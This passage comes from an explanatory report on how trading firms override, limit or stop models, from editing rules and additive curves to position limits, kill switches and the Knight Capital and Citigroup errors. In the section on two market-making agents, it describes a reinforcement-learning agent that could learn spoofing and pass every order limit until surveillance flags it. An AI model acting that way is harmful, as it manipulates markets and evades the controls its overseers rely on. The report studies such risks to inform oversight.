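Because the decomposition is unique, any two analysts would now calculate the same value for the momentum term, so an override that deletes it is repeatable. They might still disagree about whether to delete the pair term, which also depends on momentum. The stock scores 55 if they delete only the momentum term and 47 if they delete both.

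Rewriting the tree as rules doesn't help either, because it makes it easy to remove a single rule but not an input that many rules share. The tree becomes three weighted rules, one for each of its predictions, and all three mention momentum. Deleting the rule for high momentum and low volatility would cut this stock's score from 60 to 0, and deleting every rule that mentions momentum would leave no model.

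### Why a transformer is harder

A transformer's mixing weights add up to 1, so removing one event increases the weight of the others. Suppose three events carry the values +40, +25 and −15, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is

0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × (−15) = 24.5.

The last two events contribute 4.5 of this. Without the first event, their weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and together they contribute 9. In a rule model, their contribution would have stayed at 4.5. A real network also repeats the mixing several times, recalculating the weights from the altered values and applying nonlinear steps in between. The only way to learn the effect of removing an event is to run the network again.

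A manager is also more likely to want the model to ignore a pattern spread across dozens of events, such as persistent buying, than a single event. Deleting the purchases would bring older events into the network's 128-event window. Replacing them with sales would create the opposite pattern, and shuffling them would alter the timing. Each method would also change other things the network may respond to, such as volume and recent price moves, so the three methods could give different forecasts.

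A developer can get a benchmark for the tree by refitting it without the momentum column. Refitting does not provide one for a transformer trained on order-book data, because its inputs have no column for persistent buying. Chen and colleagues ran no experiment on such a model, but this reasoning supports their view that overriding one component of it is very hard.

### Rules that compensate for each other

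Deleting a weighted rule removes exactly that rule's contribution from the score, but the remaining model may perform poorly. Fitting software usually sets all the weights together, so each weight depends on the other rules.

Suppose rule A has a weight of +30 and rule B has a weight of −10. Rule A fires on 80% of the stocks where B fires and on 20% of the stocks where it does not. If the weights are accurate, the average returns are

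- B fires: 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14 basis points
- B does not fire: 0.2 × 30 = 6 basis points.

Stocks on which B fires therefore do better by 8 basis points on average, and a model containing only B would give it a weight of +8. In general,

$$w_B^{\text{alone}} = w_B + w_A\,\bigl[P(A \mid B) - P(A \mid \text{not } B)\bigr] = -10 + 30 \times 0.6 = +8.$$

If the manager deletes A and leaves B at −10, the model will mark down a group of stocks that tends to outperform, because B's weight has the wrong sign.

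Whether this matters depends on the reason for the override. If the pattern behind rule A is no longer profitable, −10 is the right weight for B, and the deletion works as intended. If the pattern still exists but the firm can no longer use it, perhaps because a data supplier has withdrawn or compliance has prohibited the source, B should have a weight of +8. A simple deletion is therefore safer for a signal that has stopped working than for one that has become unavailable, but it can take years of returns to establish that a signal has stopped working.

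Another problem is that part of an effect can move between the terms for closely related inputs while the predictions stay the same (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*). For example, if a one-month and a three-month momentum rule almost always fire together, weights of +20 and +20 give nearly the same scores as weights of +40 and 0. Deleting the one-month rule removes half of the momentum effect in the first case and all of it in the second.

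In simulated data, additive neural networks fitted to two different sets of three inputs had almost the same error, 0.528 and 0.539. One set contained the inputs that directly produced the outcome, and the other replaced one of them with a related input. A validator could not have told from performance alone which model had the right terms, and overriding the input that differed would mean something different in each model.

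A manager can reduce the danger by checking which rules tend to fire together and treating closely related ones as a group. She can also ask a developer to refit the remaining weights. Refitting a few dozen rules takes seconds, but it is retraining and can change every score in the model.

### Stocks that an override displaces

In a ranked portfolio, changing one stock's score can alter the positions in other stocks. SHARP buys the five highest-scoring stocks of 16 and shorts the five lowest. If an override moves a stock from third place to eighth, the stock in sixth place moves up and enters the portfolio, although its score hasn't changed. If the override instead moves the stock into the bottom five, SHARP shorts it, buys the stock that was sixth, and closes its short position in the stock that was twelfth.

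Deleting a bullish rule does not change the total amount invested, so the manager may exchange a stock she was worried about for a more volatile one. She needs to compare both the scores the rule affects and the full portfolio, including its industry and factor exposures, before and after the override.

### Rules run by code or by a language model

Most of SHARP's rules multiply a signal or cap it, unlike the rules in a weighted sum. If ordinary code applied them, the effect of deleting one could still be calculated exactly, but it would depend on the other rules. Suppose SHARP predicts a 5.0% return, which three rules then cut in turn by 70%, 50% and 60%, leaving 0.3%. Deleting the 70% cut raises the prediction to 1.0%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. On a stock where only the 70% rule applies, deleting it raises the prediction from 1.5% to 5.0%, a gain of 3.5 points.

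The proportional change is the same in both cases, since each prediction becomes 3.3 times as large. For positive predictions, multiplying rules therefore become a weighted sum in logarithms:

$$\log s(x) = \log s_0(x) + \sum_k c_k(x)\,\log m_k,$$

where *s*₀ is the prediction before any rule applies and *m*ₖ is the rule's multiplier. Caps do not fit this formula. Deleting SHARP's cap on confidence has no effect on a stock whose confidence was already below 0.4.

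SHARP's language model applies the rules, so none of this arithmetic is guaranteed. One company's news cannot affect another's score, because the model assesses each stock separately and code then ranks the results. But the model reads the same rubric for every stock, so deleting a rule may also change the scores of stocks that the rule did not cover.

A deleted rule may also continue to have an effect. The starting rules are conventional, so the language model was probably trained on similar advice and might still discount old news after the instruction to do so is deleted, though no longer by a specified 70%.

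Chen and colleagues contrast the rubric with free-form prompts, where they say a manual edit risks unpredictable effects elsewhere. Deleting one numbered rule is plausibly less disruptive than rewriting a paragraph, but both are edits to a prompt. The experiments do not test this difference, because they include no manual override. The free-form version that lost money had been rewritten automatically and repeatedly, which is very different from a person deliberately making one deletion.

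A firm could use stored data to test cheaply whether deleting one rule changes the scores of stocks the rule doesn't apply to. It would delete the rule and rerun the language model on stocks that clearly did not meet the rule's condition. Code can check some conditions, such as whether a stock had fewer than three articles. If the deletion doesn't affect these stocks, their scores should differ no more than they do between two runs with the same rubric. SHARP's self-reported log of the rules it used cannot replace this test.

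The firm could also limit the language model to matching news to the rubric's conditions, which is how Chen and colleagues describe its job, and have code apply the cuts and caps. The firm would then know exactly how each deletion changes the result for a given set of facts. The language model could still misread an article, but an overseer could check each of its answers separately.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe a trading system that separates the tasks in a similar way. A language model proposes and revises the rules, and a program checks them against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes, "with no model in the loop". A sample strategy for Nvidia has these rules:

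- Buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205.
- Sell everything if the price falls below $170.
- Sell 30% of the position once its gain exceeds 40%.

An operator who deletes the last rule knows that the program will hold all the shares until the price falls below $170. The wording of the other rules cannot affect the result.

AllPath has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. For five weeks, the language model could revise its own strategies without approval. It added 19 rules in that time. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. On 8 September, for example, the operator deleted an options rule that the language model had added to four strategies at once.

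These removals show that a person can override single rules in a running system, but not that the overrides improved results. Zhang and Li do not report the account's return, and they note that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. Zhang was also the operator.

AllPath also had faults that someone reading the rules could easily miss. One strategy was meant to allow purchases only while Nvidia made up less than 12% of the portfolio, but its rule gave the limit as 12. The program stored percentages as decimals, so the strategy's 20% target was 0.2. A position could never reach 12, so the limit never blocked a purchase. The language model found the error in a nightly review, and the operator approved the correction.

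In another case, all four live strategies were marked as drafts for several days. The program ignores drafts, so it did not check their stop-loss rules, although every screen showed the strategies as normal. During development, a reviewer also found that approving an old draft could undo a newer change to a stop-loss, because each revision replaced the whole file. AllPath now rejects a revision if the file has changed since the revision was drafted. Even with coded rules, a manager should confirm after an override that the program is running the edited version and that her edit has not reversed someone else's.

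### Additive models edited by hand

Additive models, which sum one curve per input, offer much of the same control as weighted rules. Setting a curve to zero removes that input's own effect on every score, and redrawing part of a curve changes the score only for stocks whose input values fall in that part. Terms for pairs of inputs complicate this, because an input's effect may also appear in several of them.

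*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents software for editing these curves by hand. In one example, a model for pneumonia patients predicted that asthma lowered the risk of death, probably because asthmatic patients received care sooner. The researchers deleted the asthma effect, since a hospital that relied on the model might have denied these patients the care they needed.

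They also tested the software with seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance. All seven gave the deletion tool the highest rating, but they disagreed about which edits to make to a loan model. The model's score fell for applicants with very little debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one of them to avoid penalising people with no debt. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, because that seemed more objective than changing it by hand.

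Wang and colleagues also show why an overall performance figure can hide the effect of an edit. Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy by only 0.0004, but it produced two new errors among the 28 patients affected. A trading firm should likewise measure an override on the stocks and days it affects, though it will be hard, as usual, to tell a real effect from noise.

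A larger experiment shows how much a sensible edit can worsen a model's performance. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* used data from Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where an earthquake would shift the ground sideways. Its additive model had learned that very shallow groundwater made this less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had shifted at two of them. The researchers replaced three curves and parts of three pair terms with shapes that matched the physics, without retraining the model.

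Accuracy on the test data fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the 109 was for a site that was very close to a river and had shaken strongly but had not shifted. The original model got this right because the pair term for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. After the edit, the term contributed +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted that the site had shifted.

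The researchers suggest that the odd curves had been compensating for something missing from the model's inputs, such as soil type. They accept the loss of accuracy in exchange for physically consistent explanations. That is reasonable for earthquakes, where the physics is well understood. A portfolio manager who redraws a momentum curve has much weaker theory to rely on, and a strange shape in the curve may be correcting for a missing input.

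One safeguard is to allow only edits that keep the model accurate. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a way to compute a set of additive models that perform about equally well. A user can ask for a curve that always falls, for example, and get a model from the set with that shape. If none has it, the software offers the closest match in the set. Editing a model freely by hand doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Trading returns are so noisy that the set would probably be very large. It would then rule out few of the manager's edits, and finding an edited model in the set would be weak evidence that the edit is harmless.

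### Linear blends of opaque signals

A firm can also take a weighted sum of the outputs of several black boxes. Suppose boosted trees score a stock at 60, a neural network scores it at 40 and a news model scores it at −10, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined score is 30 + 12 − 2 = 40. Switching off the trees lowers the score to 10, or to 20 if the firm rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.

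This is as exact as deleting a rule, although nobody can read any of the three models, because component-level override requires only that the parts are added together. Readability helps the manager decide which part to remove and predict where the change will matter. In a blend, she can switch off only a whole signal, and the weights may compensate for each other just as rule weights do.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) tried to give the opaque signals meaningful names. Their neural network turns 114 facts about a company and a summary of 123 economic indicators into nine numbers. Training pushes each number towards a figure based on analysts' forecasts, such as expected earnings per share or the level of disagreement among analysts. A linear formula then predicts the stock's return from the nine numbers alone. Kim and colleagues kept this step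 linear because a second network would have added another black box.

This structure did not reduce accuracy. On data outside the training period, the model explained 10.5% of the variation in annual returns, compared with 7.6% for the same network without the analyst targets. An overseer could switch off any of the nine numbers and calculate the effect exactly.

However, the names are only partly accurate. Even with the strongest push towards the analysts' figures, the nine numbers explained an average of 24% of the variation in those figures. The number for earnings per share reached 71%, but the one for changes in recommendations did worse than always guessing zero. A manager who switched off "changes in recommendations" would therefore be removing something other than what the label describes. The strongest push made the labels more accurate, but it also reduced the share of return variation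 explained to 9.4%.

### Correcting concepts inside a network

Kim and colleagues' model is a concept bottleneck, a network that predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the outcome. In principle, an overseer can correct a concept and let the model recompute the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where the concepts are features such as the colour of a bird's wing.

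A model's concepts rarely cover everything relevant to the outcome, so developers often let additional information pass through a side channel. This improves accuracy but can make corrections to the concepts less effective. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models relying less on the side channel respond more strongly to changes in their concepts, which makes an overseer's correct changes more helpful and mistaken ones more harmful.

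*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that corrections can still work when a model lets extra information through. Several models designed to do this responded to corrections about as well as models that mostly keep the extra information out, or better. The paper proposes that corrections work if they don't erase the extra information and if the information specific to each concept is kept separate.

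Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that even when a model meets conditions of this kind almost perfectly, replacing a wrong concept with the correct one can increase its error by any amount. The final step learns to use the predicted concepts, including their typical mistakes, together with the side channel. Correcting a concept without adjusting the side channel can therefore give the final step a combination that was absent from its training data.

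They also tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, correcting 50 concepts one at a time in many random orders. They had trained the models to perform well once all 50 concepts were correct, and on average the models did. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4% and made the average worst harm about 93% smaller, with almost no loss of accuracy.

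The remaining harm was very small, so the penalty looks useful, but developers have to include it in training, before anyone needs an override. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that accuracy rose steadily as researchers corrected more groups of concepts. The two findings are compatible because accuracy can rise on average even when many individual corrections do harm.

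Trading is probably a harder case. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of the relevant information, and no short list of concepts covers everything that moves a share price. The researchers in the bird experiments also knew the correct value of every concept, whereas a portfolio manager who changes "analyst optimism" from high to low is usually relying on her own opinion.

*ConceptTS* (2026) applies concept bottlenecks to time series such as weather data, which are closer in form to market data. It replaces the predicted concepts with true, reversed and random values and compares the resulting forecasts. A trading firm could run the same simple check before relying on an override. If reversing a concept barely changes a forecast, switching the concept off will not change it much either.

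### Editing trained trees and networks

A boosted-tree model also sums the outputs of its trees, so deleting one tree changes the score by exactly that tree's contribution. But a single tree rarely means anything on its own, because each one corrects the errors of those before it. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) finds that many trees in boosted ensembles are superfluous, since a smaller ensemble can produce identical predictions. A manager who deletes a tree might therefore remove part of an effect that the tree shares with several others.

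Changing a single prediction inside a tree is easy if there is only one tree. In the example tree, replacing −20 with 0 would affect only stocks with high momentum and high volatility. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, the same stocks pass through a different branch of each tree, alongside different groups of other stocks. It is simpler to leave the ensemble alone and add a rule to its output:

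new score = old score + 20 × [high momentum, high volatility].

This change is exact, affects only the intended stocks and works with any model that produces a score, including a transformer. But it corrects the total for one group of stocks without removing the faulty signal. If the firm later retrains the ensemble and this removes the error, the added rule will create an error in the opposite direction.

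For a neural network, the equivalent is to change its internal numbers while it runs. Wang and colleagues warn that edits to individual neurons control only a small part of a model's behaviour and are likely to have unknown effects. Mohl and colleagues had more success pushing the state of their order-book network along its order-flow direction, but over 50 simulated messages only pushes towards selling changed the order flow. A manager who pushed the network towards buying to cancel the effect of heavy selling could change the next forecast but still have no lasting control over the network's behaviour.

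## Limiting or stopping a model from outside

A firm can also restrict a model's trades without changing the model. Software checks orders, positions and losses, and blocks or reduces trading that exceeds a limit. These limits do not depend on how the model computed a score. FIA, a futures industry trade association, describes many of these controls in *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) and intends them for any trading technology, including AI.

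| Control | What triggers it | Who acts, and how fast | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-size limit | One order is too large | Software, before the order reaches the exchange | Many small orders that add up |
| Price limit | An order's price is too far from the market price | Software, before the order reaches the exchange | Bad trades at ordinary prices |
| Position limit | Holdings plus open orders could exceed a maximum | Software, before the order reaches the exchange | A bad position within the limit |
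| Loss limit | Losses over a day or longer reach a threshold | Software or a risk manager, after the loss | Small losses that continue for months |
| Hedge | Exposure to the market or another known factor is too large | Portfolio or risk manager, in minutes or at the next rebalancing | Exposures that nobody measures |
| Scaling down | Volatility or drawdown is too high | Portfolio manager, risk manager or a preset rule, in minutes to days | A faulty signal, which keeps its share of the portfolio |
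| Kill switch | Someone decides that trading must stop | An authorised trader or risk manager, almost at once after the decision | Losses on positions the firm already holds |

### Limits on orders and positions

Order-size limits mainly prevent errors such as an extra zero. FIA recommends that software also reject orders in any instrument without a set limit.

A position limit has to count open orders as well as holdings. Suppose the limit is 100,000 shares, and a model holds 60,000 and has open orders to buy another 30,000. Software that checks only holdings would accept a new order for 20,000, but the position would reach 110,000 if all the orders filled.

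Execution software splits large orders into small ones, so a firm can't rely on checking each small order separately. ESMA expects firms to limit the original order, each small order and the running total. The limit on the running total stops faulty software from buying more shares after it has filled the original order.

A price limit compares the price in an order with a reference such as the current market price. SHARP's market-on-open orders include no price, so this check would not apply to them.

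ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. Traders may not split an order to get around a hard block, and any change to the block's settings should involve the risk and compliance functions.

### Reducing exposure

A firm can remove an unwanted market exposure by adding an offsetting position. A stock's beta is the percentage it tends to move when the market moves 1%. Suppose a portfolio has bought $100 million of stocks with an average beta of 1.1 and shorted $100 million of stocks with an average beta of 0.8. Its net exposure to the market is

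1.1 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = $30 million.

Without a hedge, a 3% fall in the market would cost the portfolio about $0.9 million. Selling $30 million of index futures (contracts that follow the value of a market index) would offset this loss. The calculation uses only the portfolio's positions, so it works for any model. However, the hedge will be the wrong size if the betas change, and it may cancel a bet that the model was right to make.

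Scaling down means multiplying every position by the same fraction. For example, a firm that wants a volatility of 10% a year but expects 20% would halve its positions. Halving SHARP's scores would not reduce risk, for the same reason that its VIX rule does not. A line of code outside the model would reduce risk in the way the rule appears to, by halving all positions whenever the VIX was above 25.

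### Loss limits and kill switches

A loss limit can stop a sound model by chance. If a model's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a volatility of 1% and an average near zero, it will lose more than 2% on about six days a year. FIA recommends alerts before losses reach the limit, so the broker and the trading firm can discuss what to do.

People are often too slow to limit the damage from a fast model. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. The small order-book transformer makes about 110 forecasts in that time, and someone still has to read the alert and decide how to respond. RTS 6 therefore also requires trading to stop automatically after a preset number of repeated executions and to resume only when a designated person re-enables the system.

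RTS 6 requires a kill switch, but it cancels only unexecuted orders, so a firm that used it after SHARP had bought Nvidia would still own the shares. Some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk, so staff can close positions. FIA considers the kill switch a last resort and thinks it may be redundant if a firm, its broker and the exchange all have adequate order limits.

### The practitioners' case for outside controls

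FMSB expects that firms will sometimes be unable to trace a complex model's output to particular inputs, so it prefers output monitoring and independent controls to explanations. Firms can still check whether a forecast was accurate, and limits outside the model cap the losses from a bad forecast.

FMSB divides the uses of AI in trading into three groups. Support tools handle tasks such as turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Input modules supply forecasts or measures of market conditions to a larger trading system. In the third group, AI is part of the trading system's logic, for example by choosing which exchange to send an order to. Practitioners most often mention input modules, and FMSB understands that firms do not yet use generative AI directly in trading.

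One of FMSB's illustrative cases is a currency dealer whose language model turns news into signals. Other models use the signals to predict prices, and another layer sets the prices offered to clients. Conventional software then checks size, price and position before any trade. FMSB concludes that AI adds little risk in this case because the final checks are independent of the AI. It warns that this would change if firms built AI into the controls.

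Monitoring outputs can detect a problem much sooner in a model that makes forecasts more often. Suppose a model's accuracy at predicting whether a price will rise or fall drops from 52% to 51%. With 10,000 independent forecasts, the drop would be about two standard errors. The order-book transformer makes that many forecasts in under eight minutes, so even allowing for heavy overlap between them, a firm might detect the drop within days. Detecting the same drop in a model that predicts returns over 20 days could take years.

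FMSB is a private body led by market participants, and its report is based on discussions with its members. Those members know how their firms use AI, so the report is good evidence about current practice. It is weaker evidence that outside controls are sufficient, because the same firms would bear the cost of stricter rules on explanation and the report has no data on how often those controls have failed.

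### Two market-making agents

Another of FMSB's cases is harder for outside controls. Two dealers separately use AI agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error from rewards, and they adjust their prices and order sizes with little human input. FMSB describes three ways this could go wrong:

- Both agents react to the same event by withdrawing their quotes, which makes prices swing sharply.
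- An agent buys, mistakes the resulting price rise for a signal, and buys more.
- An agent learns that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders to execute. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation.

A position limit would eventually stop the agent that keeps buying. It would not help when both agents withdraw, because there are no orders to block. Spoofing could also pass every limit, since each order might have an acceptable size and price, and a cancelled order never becomes a position. FMSB therefore recommends separate controls to detect prohibited patterns of behaviour. Under RTS 6, automated surveillance for manipulation has to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, so an agent could spoof for a whole day before an alert is produced.

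FMSB considers these the same types of risk as in highly automated trading without AI. They do the same damage to the market, but an overseer can't check for them in the same way. Before approving a model, a compliance officer could find a rule that a programmer had written to place large orders and cancel them, but a trained agent contains no such line of code.

### The cost of blunt and precise action

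Scaling down or stopping a portfolio from outside affects its good signals as well as its bad ones. Suppose five equally weighted signals should each earn 2 basis points a day, but one has started to lose money. The table shows what the portfolio would earn each day if the bad signal lost 2 basis points or 20, assuming that the money behind a removed signal stays idle.

| Action | Bad signal loses 2 | Bad signal loses 20 |
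|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | −12 |
| Remove the bad signal | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a good signal by mistake | 4 | −14 |
| Halve all positions | 3 | −6 |
| Stop trading | 0 | 0 |

When the bad signal loses 2 basis points, halving the positions or stopping costs more than the fault does. Even removing the wrong signal is better than halving everything. But the manager also has the option of doing nothing. If she has a probability *p* of identifying the bad signal correctly, removing the signal she suspects earns more on average than doing nothing if

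$$8p + 4(1-p) > 6, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Guessing at random which of five signals to remove would be right only 20% of the time and would earn 4.8 on average, which is less than leaving the portfolio alone. Readable rules make it easier to remove a signal, but removing one helps only if the diagnosis is more likely to be right than wrong, and noisy returns make diagnosis difficult.

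When the bad signal loses 20 basis points, the best alternative to removing a signal is to stop. The manager now needs

$$8p - 14(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 64\%.$$

If the bad signal lost 1,000 basis points a day, she would need to be more than 99% sure. Stopping for a day to investigate costs at most the 8 basis points that a correct removal would have earned. The case for stopping a model before diagnosing the problem is therefore stronger when the model is losing money faster.

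Halving positions is never the most profitable choice in this example, because the profit is always midway between those from doing nothing and stopping. A firm does it to reduce risk. Halving every position halves the portfolio's volatility, while removing one of five independent, equally volatile signals reduces it by only about 11%.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, left the firm with billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

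Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and did not retest it. In July 2012 staff installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They intended to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, that server ran Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it no longer counted the shares it had traded.

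The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions. Knight ended up with a $3.5 billion long position in some stocks and a $3.15 billion short position in others, and it lost more than $460 million.

All of this was ordinary deterministic code that a programmer could read. A reviewer could have approved the new code without finding the fault, which was in old code that nobody realised was still on the eighth server. A second person checking the installation could have found it.

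Several kinds of limit would not have helped much either. The average execution was about 100 shares, too small to trigger a typical order-size limit. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A limit on net exposure would have counted only $350 million of the $6.65 billion total, because the unwanted purchases and short sales largely offset each other.

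A limit on the total position would have worked. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders. At the average pace that morning, the account would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. Knight's monitoring screen did not display limits or generate alerts, so staff had to know each limit and notice when a position passed it. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

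Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. They should have stopped the router. Instead, they wrongly guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally generated quotes from test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems had enough protection against erroneous orders.

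### Limits set too high

Limits are not enough if they are too loose. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order to sell $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the firm's controls stopped only part of the order.

The order covered 349 stocks at an average of about $1.3 billion each, below the $2 billion limit for each stock. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion, but London had no hard limit on the total, unlike the firm's New York desk. The trader also received 711 warnings in a single pop-up that displayed only the first 18 lines. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, and the trader overrode all the others.

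Further controls stopped or suspended another $170 billion. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. An independent monitoring team raised the problem by email 20 minutes later, because its system had filtered out most of the alerts. The mistake cost the firm $48 million.

The errors at Knight and Citigroup did not come from an alpha model, so making the model readable could not have prevented them. Whatever model it uses, any firm that trades automatically needs hard limits on orders and total positions, and staff with clear authority to stop trading. These controls help most against sudden errors that would otherwise cause far more trading than the firm intended.

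### Losses that outside controls handle badly

Cutting positions can make losses worse when many firms do it at once. In the week of 6 August 2007, funds using quantitative stock-trading strategies suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund or trading desk had to sell a portfolio quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar positions. Those funds' stop-loss rules and risk limits then made them sell too. Many of the funds were market-neutral, but this did not protect them from other funds trading the same stocks.

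Prices partly recovered on Friday 10 August, and funds that had reduced their positions missed some of the gain. Suppose the holdings in a $100 million portfolio fell by 10% and then rose by 6%. The portfolio would end at $95.4 million if the fund kept its positions, but at $92.7 million if it halved them after the fall.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. A follow-up paper with the same main title used simulated portfolios and found evidence that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. A fund that cut its positions did not necessarily make a mistake, since it could not have known that prices would recover. But a rule that always sells after a large loss applies whether the model has failed or other funds are selling the same stocks.

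Limits also miss slow failures. In the five-signal example, a signal that loses 2 basis points a day instead of earning 2 lowers the firm's annual return by about 10 percentage points. If the portfolio's daily volatility is 1%, that shortfall can build up without causing an unusual day or breaking any limit.

The unauthorised changes to Two Sigma's models are a real example of a lasting fault. Global Trading reports that an employee made them between November 2021 and August 2023, and that some increased the expected correlation between the altered models and the firm's other models. After such a change, every order can still have an ordinary size and price. A limit on the models' combined position might eventually restrict the trading, but it would not reveal the cause.

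## Deciding, approving and recording an override

Limits can contain a sudden error, but a slow or hidden fault remains until someone decides to change the model. Readable rules are meant to improve that decision. Researchers have tested closely related claims on several thousand people, but not on trading firm staff.

### Do people catch more mistakes in a model they can read?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while for others the model was a black box.

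The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than participants who had the eight-input black box. They would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

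A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

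A portfolio manager could make the same mistake with SHARP. She might check that the reasons for buying Nvidia match the rubric and fail to notice that the stock had already risen 16.1% in five days. However, the researchers chose their odd apartments by reading the model's coefficients, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Validators look for weaknesses in the same way before approving a model, so readability probably helps them more than it helps people approving routine trades.

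The participants were members of the public, and a professional might spot an unusual stock more easily than they spotted an unusual apartment. But the apartment model explained 82% of the variation in prices, while models of returns rarely explain more than 5%, so a portfolio manager has much less chance to learn from experience which predictions to distrust. The two remedies, writing down an estimate first and flagging unusual inputs automatically, take little enough effort that a firm can adopt them without waiting for a study of professionals.

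In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how the length and wording of rules affect readers. They recruited 900 people, but only 367 passed the practice questions and other checks, partly because many were rushing. The rules described the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly, and longer sets did not significantly reduce accuracy. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time.

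SHARP's limit of 18 rules is beyond the range that Lage and colleagues tested, but their results suggest that special terms are a bigger burden than length. SHARP's rules use the terms "signal" and "weight" without defining them. In the experiment on length, Lage and colleagues also asked people whether an answer would change if one input changed, which is the kind of question someone diagnosing a loss often has to answer. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer on these questions than on working out the original answer, and got more of them wrong.

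### What newer experiments found

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, but no better at telling correct advice from wrong. Their decisions improved because the advice was usually right. The benefit would be much smaller with an alpha model that picks the better of two stocks only slightly more than half the time.

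Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. A portfolio manager could be similarly reassured by three momentum signals that all favour a stock, even though the signals share most of their data.

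These findings fit the earlier research that Mishra and colleagues summarise. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Another meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Some people may not read the explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to its initial assumption, participants did not read every explanation in detail.

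### Letting people adjust a model

People often stop using a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust it. In the first of three studies, 288 people forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

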